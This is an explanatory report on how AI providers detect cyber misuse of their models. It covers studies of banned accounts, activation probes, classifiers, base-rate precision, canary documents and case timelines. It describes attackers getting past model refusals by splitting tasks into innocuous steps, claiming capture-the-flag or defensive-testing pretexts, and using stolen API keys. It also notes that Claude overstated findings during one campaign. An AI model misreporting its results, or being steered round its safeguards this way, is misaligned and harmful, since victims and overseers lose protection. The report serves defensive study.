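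Providers therefore often use information from outside an account to help identify who is behind it. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes users who were refining a remote-access trojan and password-stealing programs. OpenAI linked them to Russian-speaking criminal groups because they had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups.

A series of requests can show intent that no single request does. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* mentions Russian-language operators who asked ChatGPT for malware directly and, after it blocked them, asked for coding help one step at a time. Each step could pass as normal programming, but the order of the steps reveals the intent. APT45, a North Korean group, sent Gemini thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software vulnerabilities and check whether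 the code for exploiting them worked. Graziano and colleagues similarly found malware authors on Anubis by grouping successive versions of a file.

The method works only if the provider can tell that the requests belong together. The makers of ScopeCreep, malware hidden in a tool for gamers, opened several temporary ChatGPT accounts and used each for a single change to the code. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the security website CISO2CISO, the attackers had apparently used the model to speed up their work, which "paradoxically" allowed the company to identify and disrupt them quickly. OpenAI's partners took down the online repository that held the malware, which may have limited the harm.

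The difference in the table's last row affects what a provider should do with such evidence. A scanning service only tests an attacker's program, whereas an AI model may improve it. An attacker therefore has a reason to give the model more context than a scanner would need, and the provider has a chance to refuse. But if the model helps before the provider notices, the attacker keeps the improved code.

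### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Companies choose which cases to publish, and the striking ones may not represent what attackers usually ask for. Guru and colleagues studied a broader sample of 832 banned accounts. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers selected those whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. They summarized each account, identified the techniques in the summary and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

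| What the account used the model for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Any technique for evading defences | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising code or files | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | about 55% |
| Hiding malicious code inside another running program | 30.3% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

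The same account can appear in several rows. By number of observations rather than accounts, four late-stage tactics (gaining higher privileges, moving between computers, copying data out and causing damage) together made up only 8.7% of the total.

Early warning is easier when misuse is concentrated in the preparation stage, because the attacker still has work to do. Someone asking for help with malware has to finish it, get it onto a victim's computer and avoid detection before any harm occurs. Meanwhile, the provider can investigate the account and tell others what it has found. Most of the methods are also familiar. TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions in the 2026 data breach report by Verizon, a telecoms company that worked with Anthropic on it, involved uncommon techniques. A company that received a warning would therefore usually have known defences available.

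However, an ATT&CK category describes what a technique does in an attack, not when the user asked about it. A program that collects files from a victim's computer belongs to a late stage even if its author has no victim yet. Attackers can also do early-stage work during an attack, as TEMP.Zagros did when it worked on new tools with a campaign already under way. Guru and colleagues do not report the time between the requests and any attacks that followed, so their figures suggest that long lead times are possible but do not measure them.

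### The move towards live operations

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and the mix of requests changed too. Developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Account discovery, in which an attacker lists the user accounts on a system, rose by 8.9%, and automated copying of stolen data rose by 6.2%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) interprets this as a move from getting into networks to working inside them.

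Behaviour changed much less than risk did. The most common techniques stayed nearly the same, and the median account used 16 of them in both halves of the year. If many accounts had scores just below the threshold for medium risk, a slight increase would have moved them over it. The jump in risk is therefore weak evidence that attackers had become much more dangerous, although the direction of the change still matters.

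If this trend continues, warnings will give less notice, since an attacker who asks a model to list the accounts on a company's network has usually broken in already. Such requests can be more informative than requests for malware, because the results of the attacker's commands may contain the names of the victim's computers and users. The provider then knows whom to warn, perhaps while the attacker is still copying the data.

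Ynetnews' *Google* reports a case, described by Google, in which a financially motivated attacker broke into a company's cloud systems and only then planned, built and ran a large campaign to steal passwords from there, all in less than six hours. An AI agent managed the scanning, fixed problems and changed network addresses to avoid detection. A request to build a tool would have given that company no advance notice, though some of the later targets might have had a few hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for November describes threat actors increasingly moving from basic prompting to systems in which several AI agents work autonomously.

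### A score for concern, not for success

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score by adding three parts:

risk score = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30)

The threat part covers how clear the user's intent is, how skilled the user seems, what the user does to avoid detection and whether the account matches intelligence about known groups. The vulnerability part covers how far the model could enable the harm, with more points for tools such as Claude Code that can act automatically. The impact part covers actual or potential consequences.

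Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, since an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues added them instead because they wanted to know which cases deserve a defender's attention. In one of their examples, an attacker has built working malware with Claude but has no known victim. If this attacker gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, multiplying gives a risk of zero, while adding gives 60 out of 100. In their other example, a beginner accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program while experimenting. The beginner has no harmful intent, but Anthropic would still want to know that its model had made the program.

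Addition is better for early warning because an attack that has not happened yet has no victims to count, but it makes the score harder to interpret. The researchers state that the score only measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of an attack, and the study does not test whether people with high scores went on to do more harm than people with low ones.

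Attackers' scores were only weakly related to their skill and to the number of techniques they used. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. The researchers removed the points for skill first to avoid comparing skill partly with itself. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which here is about 8% for skill and 7% for the number of techniques.

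Anthropic reports that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The gap is presumably small because the model supplies much of the knowledge that beginners lack. The espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The campaign stood out because the attackers had Claude carry out long chains of steps on its own, which ATT&CK has no category for. A provider that investigated only users who seemed expert, or only those who used the most techniques, would miss many of the accounts that worried Anthropic most.

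### What banned accounts cannot show

The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how many attackers the company missed. It also has no comparison group of ordinary users to show how many programmers and security researchers make similar requests. Without this information, readers cannot calculate the detection rate, false positive rate or precision of Anthropic's methods.

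The weak correlations are similarly limited because they cover only banned users. Skill or variety of techniques might still help separate attackers from other users, even if these traits do little to rank attackers.

Bans may also make attackers' use of AI look more focused on preparation than it is. Somebody Anthropic bans for writing malware can't later use the same account to ask Claude for help inside a victim's network. Such bans could explain some of the gap between the 69% who developed capabilities and the 6.5% who moved through a network. Selecting well-documented accounts may have the opposite effect, because it may favour people who had used Claude for longer and asked for more. The study does not report the size of either effect.

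It also treats each account as one actor, although a person can have several accounts and several people can share one. The figures cover only users of Anthropic's models. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says we can now assume that all threat actors use AI in some capacity. If he is right, Anthropic's sample includes only a small share of the threat actors who use AI.

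### What a refused request indicates

A hacker linked to China asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities in a system they had already compromised, and Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. When the hacker claimed to be playing capture the flag, a contest in which people practise breaking into systems set up for the purpose, Gemini gave useful information. The hacker then began many other requests with the same excuse, including ones about phishing and attacks on particular email software. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that these questions would have been harmless from a real contestant.

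If Google had seen only the first question and the refusal, it would have known little about who was asking, since harmless users probe safeguards too. A refusal shows only that the request fell in a category the provider restricts. The excuse also reveals little about the user, because hackers choose excuses that many users could truthfully give.

A refused request is more useful as a warning when it contains a fact that someone doing an exercise would not need. The user who asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister named the target, so OpenAI learned of the plan even though ChatGPT refused. TEMP.Zagros posed as a student, and its refused questions alone would not have revealed its control server to Google, which found the server in the script.

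The user's later behaviour is also evidence. UNC795, a Chinese group, returned to Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research for its intrusions, even though the model refused to build what Google's policies forbid. Curious people are more likely to lose interest, but a student with a deadline may be just as persistent, and a provider that sees only the refusals cannot tell the student from an attacker.

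## Telling attackers from ordinary users

A large provider has many users like that student and presumably few attackers, and its staff cannot read everybody's messages, so software has to do most of the sorting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical company might do this. The company checks users' identities when they register. Automatic filters examine every request and answer, block the harmful ones and log them. If a user keeps sending suspicious requests, the company suspends their account, then warns them and finally bans them. A person reviews the most serious cases and reports those users to the authorities.

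In a system like this, people review only what the software flags, so an attacker the filters miss may never be noticed unless a tip arrives from outside, as it did with SweetSpecter.

### Checking each request

The simplest filter is a classifier that checks a single prompt for forbidden requests. It can catch a user who openly asks for ransomware, but it doesn't examine the model's answer or the user's earlier prompts.

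Anthropic ran into the first of these limits with its filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version that checked the prompt with one classifier and the answer with another. Testers got past it with exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous on its own. Anthropic's newer classifier checks the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one, about half the rate.

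Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive. Anthropic therefore has a small classifier screen all traffic and pass doubtful exchanges (about 10% in one version) to a larger, more accurate one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users because it does not block anything itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a model trained to apply OpenAI's rules decides which answers to block.

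Anthropic ran its finished system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the original filters. Since nearly all of the traffic was presumably harmless, the false positive rate cannot have been much above 0.05%. The figure does not measure how many dangerous requests the system would have missed.

Cyberattacks are harder to filter for because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. A company may pay a security tester to break into its systems, and the tester's requests can look just like an attacker's.

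### Detectors inside the model

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) it processes into long lists of numbers called activations, which partly reflect what the text is about. A small classifier called a probe can learn which patterns of activations tend to occur with harmful requests. Because the model already computes these activations, a probe requires little extra computation.

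Google DeepMind tested probes on its model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect cyberattack requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares the probes with Gemini itself, instructed to look for attacks in the text. These are the error rates of the probe the researchers chose for further study and of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test prompts | Type of error | Probe | Gemini |
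|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 7% | 14% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 11% | 20% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks that emerge over several messages | Miss | 26% | 14% |
| Attack requests disguised as part of a story | Miss | 42% | 21% |

The harmless security questions included requests to explain a famous break-in or to check the user's own code for weaknesses. The probe flagged these questions about ten times as often as ordinary prompts, so a security professional or student would set it off far more often than other users.

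Kramár and colleagues at Google accepted this deliberately. A detector scores each prompt and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. When choosing the threshold, the researchers gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks and 25 times the weight of false alarms on security questions. They reasoned that attacks are very rare and that a filter should almost never disturb ordinary users. They also had Gemini decide the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

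Reflection AI, another model developer, built a probe for long sessions in which a model works as an agent. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe is a classifier that updates its score at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation to teach it where in a session the harm occurs. In one test conversation, a user asked the model to permanently destroy billing records and presented this as routine clean-up. The probe raised an alarm at that request and again when the model began to comply. Kimi K3, a language model that checked the same text, did not raise an alarm.

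Over the whole test set, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces and wrongly flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations. Kimi K3 detected 72.7% of the harmful pieces at a comparable setting. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on labels from the same source as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. A language model produced the labels by answering a series of questions about each piece. The researchers left out of the test any piece it could not clearly label, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

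The probe's advantage shrank on isolated requests. It detected 78.7% of 1,000 harmful requests, compared with 75.5% for Kimi K3, but it also flagged more of the 750 harmless ones, 5.73% compared with 2.93%. The probe flagged a much smaller share of harmless coding sessions, 18 of 3,217 (0.56%).

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by an automated attacker that had tried to get past the model's own defences. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attempts succeeded. With it, 0.56% succeeded without setting off an alarm. The attacker had never faced the probe and couldn't adapt to it, yet for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attempt went unnoticed.

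Monitors can also raise an alarm at the wrong moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on harmful tasks that an agent carried out in small steps. The best-performing kind, which looked at the agent's actions, raised its first alarm during the harmful part of the session in only 33–50% of the harmful cases. The monitors also flagged sessions in which the agent had refused to help. These flags are mistakes for a filter meant to block harmful answers, but they may be useful for early warning because a refused request is still a misuse attempt.

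### Scoring an account over time

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that misuse spread over many separate requests is hard to detect because each request can look harmless. Detectors that consider a user's history showed promise.

Isak and Dressman (2026) used 336 scenarios in *Magnet* to measure how much a user's history helps in detecting attacks. When a detector judged each session separately, 96.2% of its alarms were right, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks. Their own detector, Magnet, keeps a list for each user of the potentially harmful things the model has produced. It adds to the list after every session and raises an alarm once the list contains enough parts of a known kind of attack. Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, and its other published scores imply that about 95% of its alarms were right. Adding harmless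 sessions to a user's history made little difference.

A quarter of the attacks still went undetected, and an attack that no expert had described in advance probably would too. Waiting for a history to build up also reduces lead time, because a detector that needs three sessions to flag a user cannot give a warning before the third.

OpenAI assesses each account by combining several signals. For instance, repeated attempts to chain exploits can count against a user. According to OpenAI, accounts that pass a risk threshold go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The model also refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

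Choosing the right signals is difficult, since neither an attacker's skill nor the number of techniques they use predicts their risk score well. About 80% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code, but whether an account used Claude Code, the chat website or direct access through other software was almost unrelated to how risky it was. Anthropic is now developing signals based on how people run the model, such as long chains of steps without human involvement. Ordinary programmers also leave agents to work alone, so these signals will produce false alarms too.

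### Linking accounts and investigating them

An account's history is incomplete if the attacker has other accounts. Magnet follows a single user ID, and Isak and Dressman left linking accounts to future work, suggesting payment details, devices and internet addresses as possible links. These can reveal a banned user who returns under another name. They can also connect strangers, because everyone in a student dormitory may share an internet address, and a stolen payment card links the thief to its owner.

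OpenAI says some requests from other companies' software arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, so its monitor for misbehaving models can check them individually but cannot link them into a single session. A monitor for human attackers would face the same difficulty.

Identity checks make linking accounts easier, since a banned user has to find another identity. They can also rule out legitimate security workers as suspects. Anthropic handles risky requests that could serve either attack or defence through its Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. If most professional testers join, the remaining suspicious requests are more likely to come from attackers. But an attacker may take over a verified account, a risk OpenAI plans for.

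Human investigators can use evidence that no classifier has. They can compare a domain name in a prompt with reports of earlier attacks, or look for the same person on a criminal forum. Guru and colleagues do not say how many of Anthropic's 832 accounts were found by investigators rather than automated safeguards. Investigators also have limited time, so a detection system is of little use to them if nearly all the cases it sends are harmless.

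### What the published rates count

Here are the main published figures beside those of the malware study. The detection rate is the share of real cases that a detector flags. The false positive rates for the last two detectors that worked on test scenarios are calculated from their reported scores, assuming that half of the scenarios were attacks.

| Detector | What it judged | Detection rate | False positive rate |
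|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifier | 157 hand-labelled groups of files | 97.4% | 3.7% |
| Reflection AI's probe | 6,282 test conversations | 93.1% of harmful pieces | 5.44% of harmless conversations |
| Reflection AI's probe | 1,750 isolated test requests | 78.7% | 5.73% |
| Reflection AI's probe | 3,217 harmless coding sessions | Not applicable | 0.56% |
| Google's probe | Short test prompts | 91% | 0.7% for ordinary prompts, 7% for security questions |
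| Google's probe | Test conversations of several messages | 74% | 11% |
| Session-by-session detector | 336 test scenarios | 44.6% | About 2% |
| Magnet | The same scenarios, across each user's sessions | 75.0% | About 4% |
| Anthropic's weapons filter | One month of live traffic | Unknown | At most about 0.05% |

Only Anthropic's filter ran on live traffic, and its figure comes without a detection rate. About half of Reflection AI's test conversations came from recorded use of deployed systems, and the rest were synthetic or came from vendors. OpenAI tested its misuse monitor on synthetic examples, borderline cases from real traffic, and conversations its investigators wanted it to catch. A collection like this can show whether a monitor is improving, but it doesn't contain attackers in their real proportions and cannot include attackers nobody noticed.

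No provider appears to publish a detection rate for real attackers. To calculate one, a provider would have to know how many attackers it had missed. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. It attributes these gaps partly to how quickly companies develop and release models, which makes it hard to collect systematic data.

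The percentages in the table count different things, so they don't provide a fair ranking of the detectors. Reflection AI's harmful conversations contained an average of nearly nine harmful pieces each. A probe that misses one piece may catch the next, so 93.1% is not the share of harmful conversations it would catch.

False alarms add up in a similar way, so the rate per exchange is a poor guide to the rate per account. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, and its mistakes are independent. A user with 1,000 harmless exchanges would then have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice the mistakes would cluster, so a few people with unusual jobs would set off many alarms and most people would set off none.

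Real cases also made up a far larger share of what the malware classifier had to judge, because filters had already removed nearly everything else. It flagged about half of the groups that Graziano and colleagues gave it, and its error rates imply that about half did come from someone developing a program. A provider's first detector, by contrast, has to work on nearly everybody who uses the service.

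The malware study's false alarm rate is imprecise because it is based on only about three mistakes. Larger tests are also imprecise when the rate is very low. Alfano and colleagues point out that even a detector with no false alarms in their 3,217 coding sessions could have an actual false alarm rate as high as 0.12%. Among millions of users, that rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

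### Why most alarms would be false

How many alarms are real depends on the base rate, meaning how common attackers are among everyone the detector checks. If *r* is the detection rate, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the base rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The numerator is the share of all cases that are real and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that are harmless but flagged by mistake.

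In the malware study's labelled set, 66 of the 157 groups were real, so *p* was 42%. With a detection rate of 97.4% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, precision is about 95%, meaning that nearly every alarm would be correct.

Now suppose that a provider has a detector with the same error rates for accounts, and that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, a figure chosen purely for illustration. Among a million accounts, 100 would belong to attackers, and the detector would flag about 97 of them. It would also flag 3.7% of the 999,900 harmless accounts, or nearly 37,000. Only about 1 alarm in 380 would be real, even though the detector's error rates are unchanged.

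Even if attackers were ten times as common, at 1 in 1,000, only about 1 alarm in 39 would be real.

For half of the alarms to be real at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector would have to flag as many harmless accounts as attackers. That means flagging about 97 of 999,900 harmless accounts, a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. Improving the detection rate barely helps, since it is already close to 100%. Even at a false positive rate of 0.05% for whole accounts, far below 3.7%, about five alarms in six would be false.

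It would also be hard to prove that a detector had reached a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. By a standard statistical rule, a tester would need about 30,000 harmless accounts without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Someone would also have to confirm that all the accounts were harmless.

Providers can tell attackers from ordinary users more accurately by using several checks in a row. In the example, the first detector leaves about 97 attackers and 37,000 harmless users. A second check with the same error rates would leave 95 attackers and about 1,370 harmless users. A third would leave 92 attackers and 51 harmless users, so nearly two thirds of the users still flagged would be attackers.

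This calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, which is too optimistic. A professional security tester who confuses one classifier will probably confuse the next, because both respond to the same kind of request. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers partly pick up different signals, so combining them helps somewhat. If an investigator finds the user's domain name in a victim's records, that is a different kind of evidence, and it can distinguish the attacker from the tester.

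Starting with a smaller group also helps. For instance, a provider could check only accounts that share a payment card with a banned account. Attackers would be much more common in this group, so a larger share of the alarms would be real, but the provider would miss every attacker outside it.

### Marked files

Defenders can also give a provider something to look for that ordinary users almost never send. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations plant realistic documents, each containing a hidden identifier, among their files. If a thief sends one to an AI model to find out what is in it, the provider can recognise the identifier before the model processes the text.

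The mark is an identifier hidden in the text itself, so it can survive copying and pasting. The organisation can hide it by substituting look-alike characters or adding invisible ones, or by having a small language model write a false document whose word choices encode it. The organisation derives each identifier from a secret key, and an innocent document is extremely unlikely to contain a valid one by chance.

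Raz and colleagues recovered the identifier from every document after ordinary handling, such as copying and changing formats, and after routine cleaning of the text. When they deliberately altered the text to destroy the marks, 97% of documents that combined word choice with hidden characters still kept the identifier. With a bad combination of methods, recovery fell to zero because one mark disturbed the other. There were no false positives.

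The New York University researchers also tested the system on simulated ransomware modelled on PromptLock. The malware sent files to a language model to decide what to steal and encrypt. The filter detected the marked files and blocked the upload during reconnaissance, before the malware encrypted anything.

This largely avoids the base-rate problem, because a false positive rate close to zero leaves few false alarms however rare attackers are. The identifier also shows which organisation the document came from, so the provider would know whom to warn, which is often unclear from a suspicious prompt.

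But an alarm proves only that somebody sent the document, and that person may have been an employee who wanted a summary. Raz and colleagues mention that Samsung employees pasted company source code into ChatGPT in 2023. A marked file would have set off the same alarm for them as for a thief. The organisation can check whether one of its staff was responsible, which is easier than working out a stranger's intentions from a prompt.

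The 97% is the share of altered documents in which the mark survived, not the share of attackers the method would catch. The method can catch only attackers who pick up a marked file and send it to a provider that runs the check. It would miss an attacker who uses AI only to write malware, because that attacker has no stolen documents to send. It would also have missed the original PromptLock, which used a model that ran locally.

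Even when the method works, the warning comes only after the attacker has access to the organisation's files. The hospital in the opening example would get no warning while the attacker was repairing his fake login page. It might learn of the break-in when he asked a model to sort through the stolen records, in time to cut off his access before he locked the originals.

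## How much warning the documented cases gave

A marked file can alert the hospital only once the attacker is inside. The main evidence on whether providers catch real attackers any sooner is the case reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish about misuse of their models. These reports usually show how far an attack had got when the provider stepped in, but they leave out most of the dates needed to calculate lead time.

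The amount of warning also depends on who would receive it, because many attackers attack a series of victims. Suppose an attacker sends his first suspicious request on the 1st of the month, breaks into one company on the 4th and plans to break into another on the 21st. If the provider notices him only on the 11th, the first company gets no warning, though it could have had three days' warning if the provider had noticed the first request immediately. The second company can still have ten days' warning if someone tells it.

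Discovering misuse before any attack can help every target, but discovering it in the middle of a campaign can help only the targets not yet attacked. If the attacker has already finished, the discovery may help investigators, but it is too late to warn anyone.

### The cyber cases

The table draws on Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and September 2026 report, and on Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 report. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for an actor it has seen misusing AI. The cases from the September 2026 report have no exact detection dates, but Anthropic disrupted all of them between December 2025 and August 2026.

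| Case | First visible misuse | Detection | First known harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, data theft and extortion | No date | June 2025 | No date | At least 17 organisations potentially affected in one month |
| GTG-1002, Chinese state espionage | No date | Mid-September 2025 | No date | About 30 targets, a handful of confirmed intrusions |
| Chinese campaign against Vietnam | No date, but the campaign lasted nine months | No date | No date | Apparent break-ins at telecoms companies and government databases |
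| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | No date | No exact date | No date | More than 20 targets, mail stolen from at least eight |
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | No date, but they used one stolen key for about three weeks | No exact date | No date | Several large thefts, one affecting about 200 customers of a software company |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | No date | No exact date | No date | About 50 targets, several breached |
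| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminal | No date | No exact date | No date | Stolen keys from an AI company, then attacks on about 30 others |
| GTG-50029, lone hacktivist | Spring 2026 | No exact date | No date | 42 targets, at least 14 breached |
| UNC6418, phishing | No date | No date | "Shortly after" its research on Gemini | Phishing messages to every account it had looked up |
| Russian-speaking malware developer | No date | No date | Unclear | Malware on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude writing it |
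| North Korean fake job offers | None, only new accounts on 22 October 2024 | Immediate | No date | No prompts sent, but the campaign later reached more than 140 victims |

No row has dates for both the first misuse and the first harm, so readers cannot calculate the lead time for any case. The order of events is clearer. The table includes eight campaigns in which attackers used Claude to break into organisations, from GTG-2002 down to GTG-50029. In all eight, the attackers had apparently breached at least one victim before Anthropic stopped them.

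In the published intrusion cases, providers most often discovered the campaign while it was under way. This was too late for the first victims, but many of the attackers were still active and had other targets. It is much less clear how many of those targets received a warning. None of the reports describes an organisation that heard from a provider and then blocked the attack.

### One victim every two days

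The actor behind GTG-2002 used Claude Code to scan thousands of VPN systems, which let employees connect to an office network remotely. The actor broke into some of the networks, stole data and threatened to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands typically ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

If the attacks on the 17 organisations were spread evenly over the month, an alarm raised after a full week would still have come before about 13 of them. Identifying those 13 in advance would have been harder, because an attacker who scans thousands of systems may not yet know which ones he will enter. But once he picks a network and tells Claude Code to attack it, the target appears in his commands.

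Anthropic apparently found this actor through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which investigators search for attackers without waiting for an alert. It found the nine-month campaign against Vietnam the same way. After the extortion case, it began building a classifier for this type of activity. Anthropic shared technical indicators with partners but does not mention contacting the 17 organisations in its account of the case.

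### Ten days of investigation

The group behind GTG-1002 told Claude they worked for security companies and were running defensive tests. They split their attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity, but that the deception had hidden the group long enough for it to launch its campaign.

The attacks happened too quickly to allow much warning. In one example that Anthropic describes, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a vulnerability, write code to exploit it and begin exploring the network. A human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Even if Anthropic had raised an alarm at the first scan, the target would have had less than four hours to respond.

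Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinating with authorities. Some organisations may well have received a warning before the group got into their systems, so this is the most promising case of warning to later victims.

The group broke into a handful of its 30 or so targets. Some of its attacks on the other 25 or so had probably failed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the group, so Anthropic should not get credit for saving all of them. Claude also hurt the campaign by overstating its findings, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic does not say how many targets the group had yet to attack when the bans began.

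### A stolen key and a long list of customers

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole API keys from companies that use Claude and used the keys to run their own attacks. They used one key for roughly three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued to attack a nonprofit they had already breached.

Anthropic points out that stolen keys help attackers hide, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. But stolen keys can also provide early warning, since a key suddenly being used to attack strangers suggests that its owner has been hacked. The provider can then warn at least that customer, even if it doesn't know whom the attacker will target next.

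The affiliates also attacked software companies to reach their customers. They breached one company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate networks. A login token lets its holder into an account without a password. A warning partway through those 34 hours could have let companies cancel tokens that the attackers had copied but not yet used.

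Anthropic says that it engaged authorities, industry partners and victims to deal with the threats. It does not say when it contacted the victims.

The lone hacktivist behind GTG-50029 also relied on stolen keys, for a month. The hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The other 28 may have resisted, or the attacker may not have reached them yet. The actor behind GTG-50020 moved faster, finding a way to steal keys from one AI company and then trying similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The first theft revealed the method, so a quick warning might have helped the other companies, even without a list of targets.

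### Who was on the Russian target list

GTG-20006 is an espionage group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard. It stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. It also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to send malware to guests.

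CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations. But Anthropic's total also includes targets the group was still researching or planning to attack, and the company does not say how many there were.

The group's AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. Fingerprints of the files would therefore have gone out of date quickly, while a warning to a Ukrainian ministry that it was on the list would have stayed useful for longer.

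Microsoft published a report on the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026. Anthropic mentions the report but does not say whether it had found the group by then, so it is unclear which company could have warned the hotels first.

The members of GTG-10007, including two undergraduates in the Chinese province of Hunan, had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown vulnerabilities. One of their automated searches produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month. The case gave defenders a different kind of opportunity, because a provider that sees such a vulnerability can tell the manufacturer, and a repair protects every customer, including those the attackers have not yet thought of targeting. Anthropic does not say in its account whether it told the manufacturers.

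### Cyber cases stopped in preparation

Among the documented cases, that of GTG-30006, an Iranian actor, comes closest to Anthropic stopping a cyberattack while the attacker was still building tools. The actor used 16 free accounts to develop fake login pages, tools for stealing email and a program that records keystrokes, all to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the actor split the work into smaller pieces.

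Anthropic writes that the actor used Claude to build and test the email tools and not for live operations, but that does not rule out attacks elsewhere. The investigators also found code to destroy the browser data of a particular Windows user, whom the actor may have chosen as a victim. It is therefore safer to say that the warning came before any known harm, since some harm may have gone undetected.

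An even earlier intervention had limited effect. In October 2024, a North Korean group created four Claude accounts for a campaign in which it offers software developers fake jobs and sends them malware. The accounts used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already published. Anthropic's automated system banned two accounts at once, and the group abandoned the others without sending a prompt.

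This completely cut off the group's access to Claude but gave little warning, because the accounts contained no targets or plans. The group continued without Claude, and Anthropic reports that outside researchers later counted more than 140 victims.

Samples of the Russian-speaking developer's malware were uploaded to VirusTotal from Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic thinks the uploads may mean that the malware was already in use, but the developer could also have been testing it, as on the scanning services described earlier. Either way, a provider that reviewed suspicious accounts once a day would usually have been too late to stop the code from leaving its platform.

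Google's clearest case of an attack stopped during preparation did not depend on its own AI records. Several criminals were planning to break into many systems at once through a flaw in a popular web-based tool for administering computers. The flaw was a zero-day, one the tool's makers did not know about, and it let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check.

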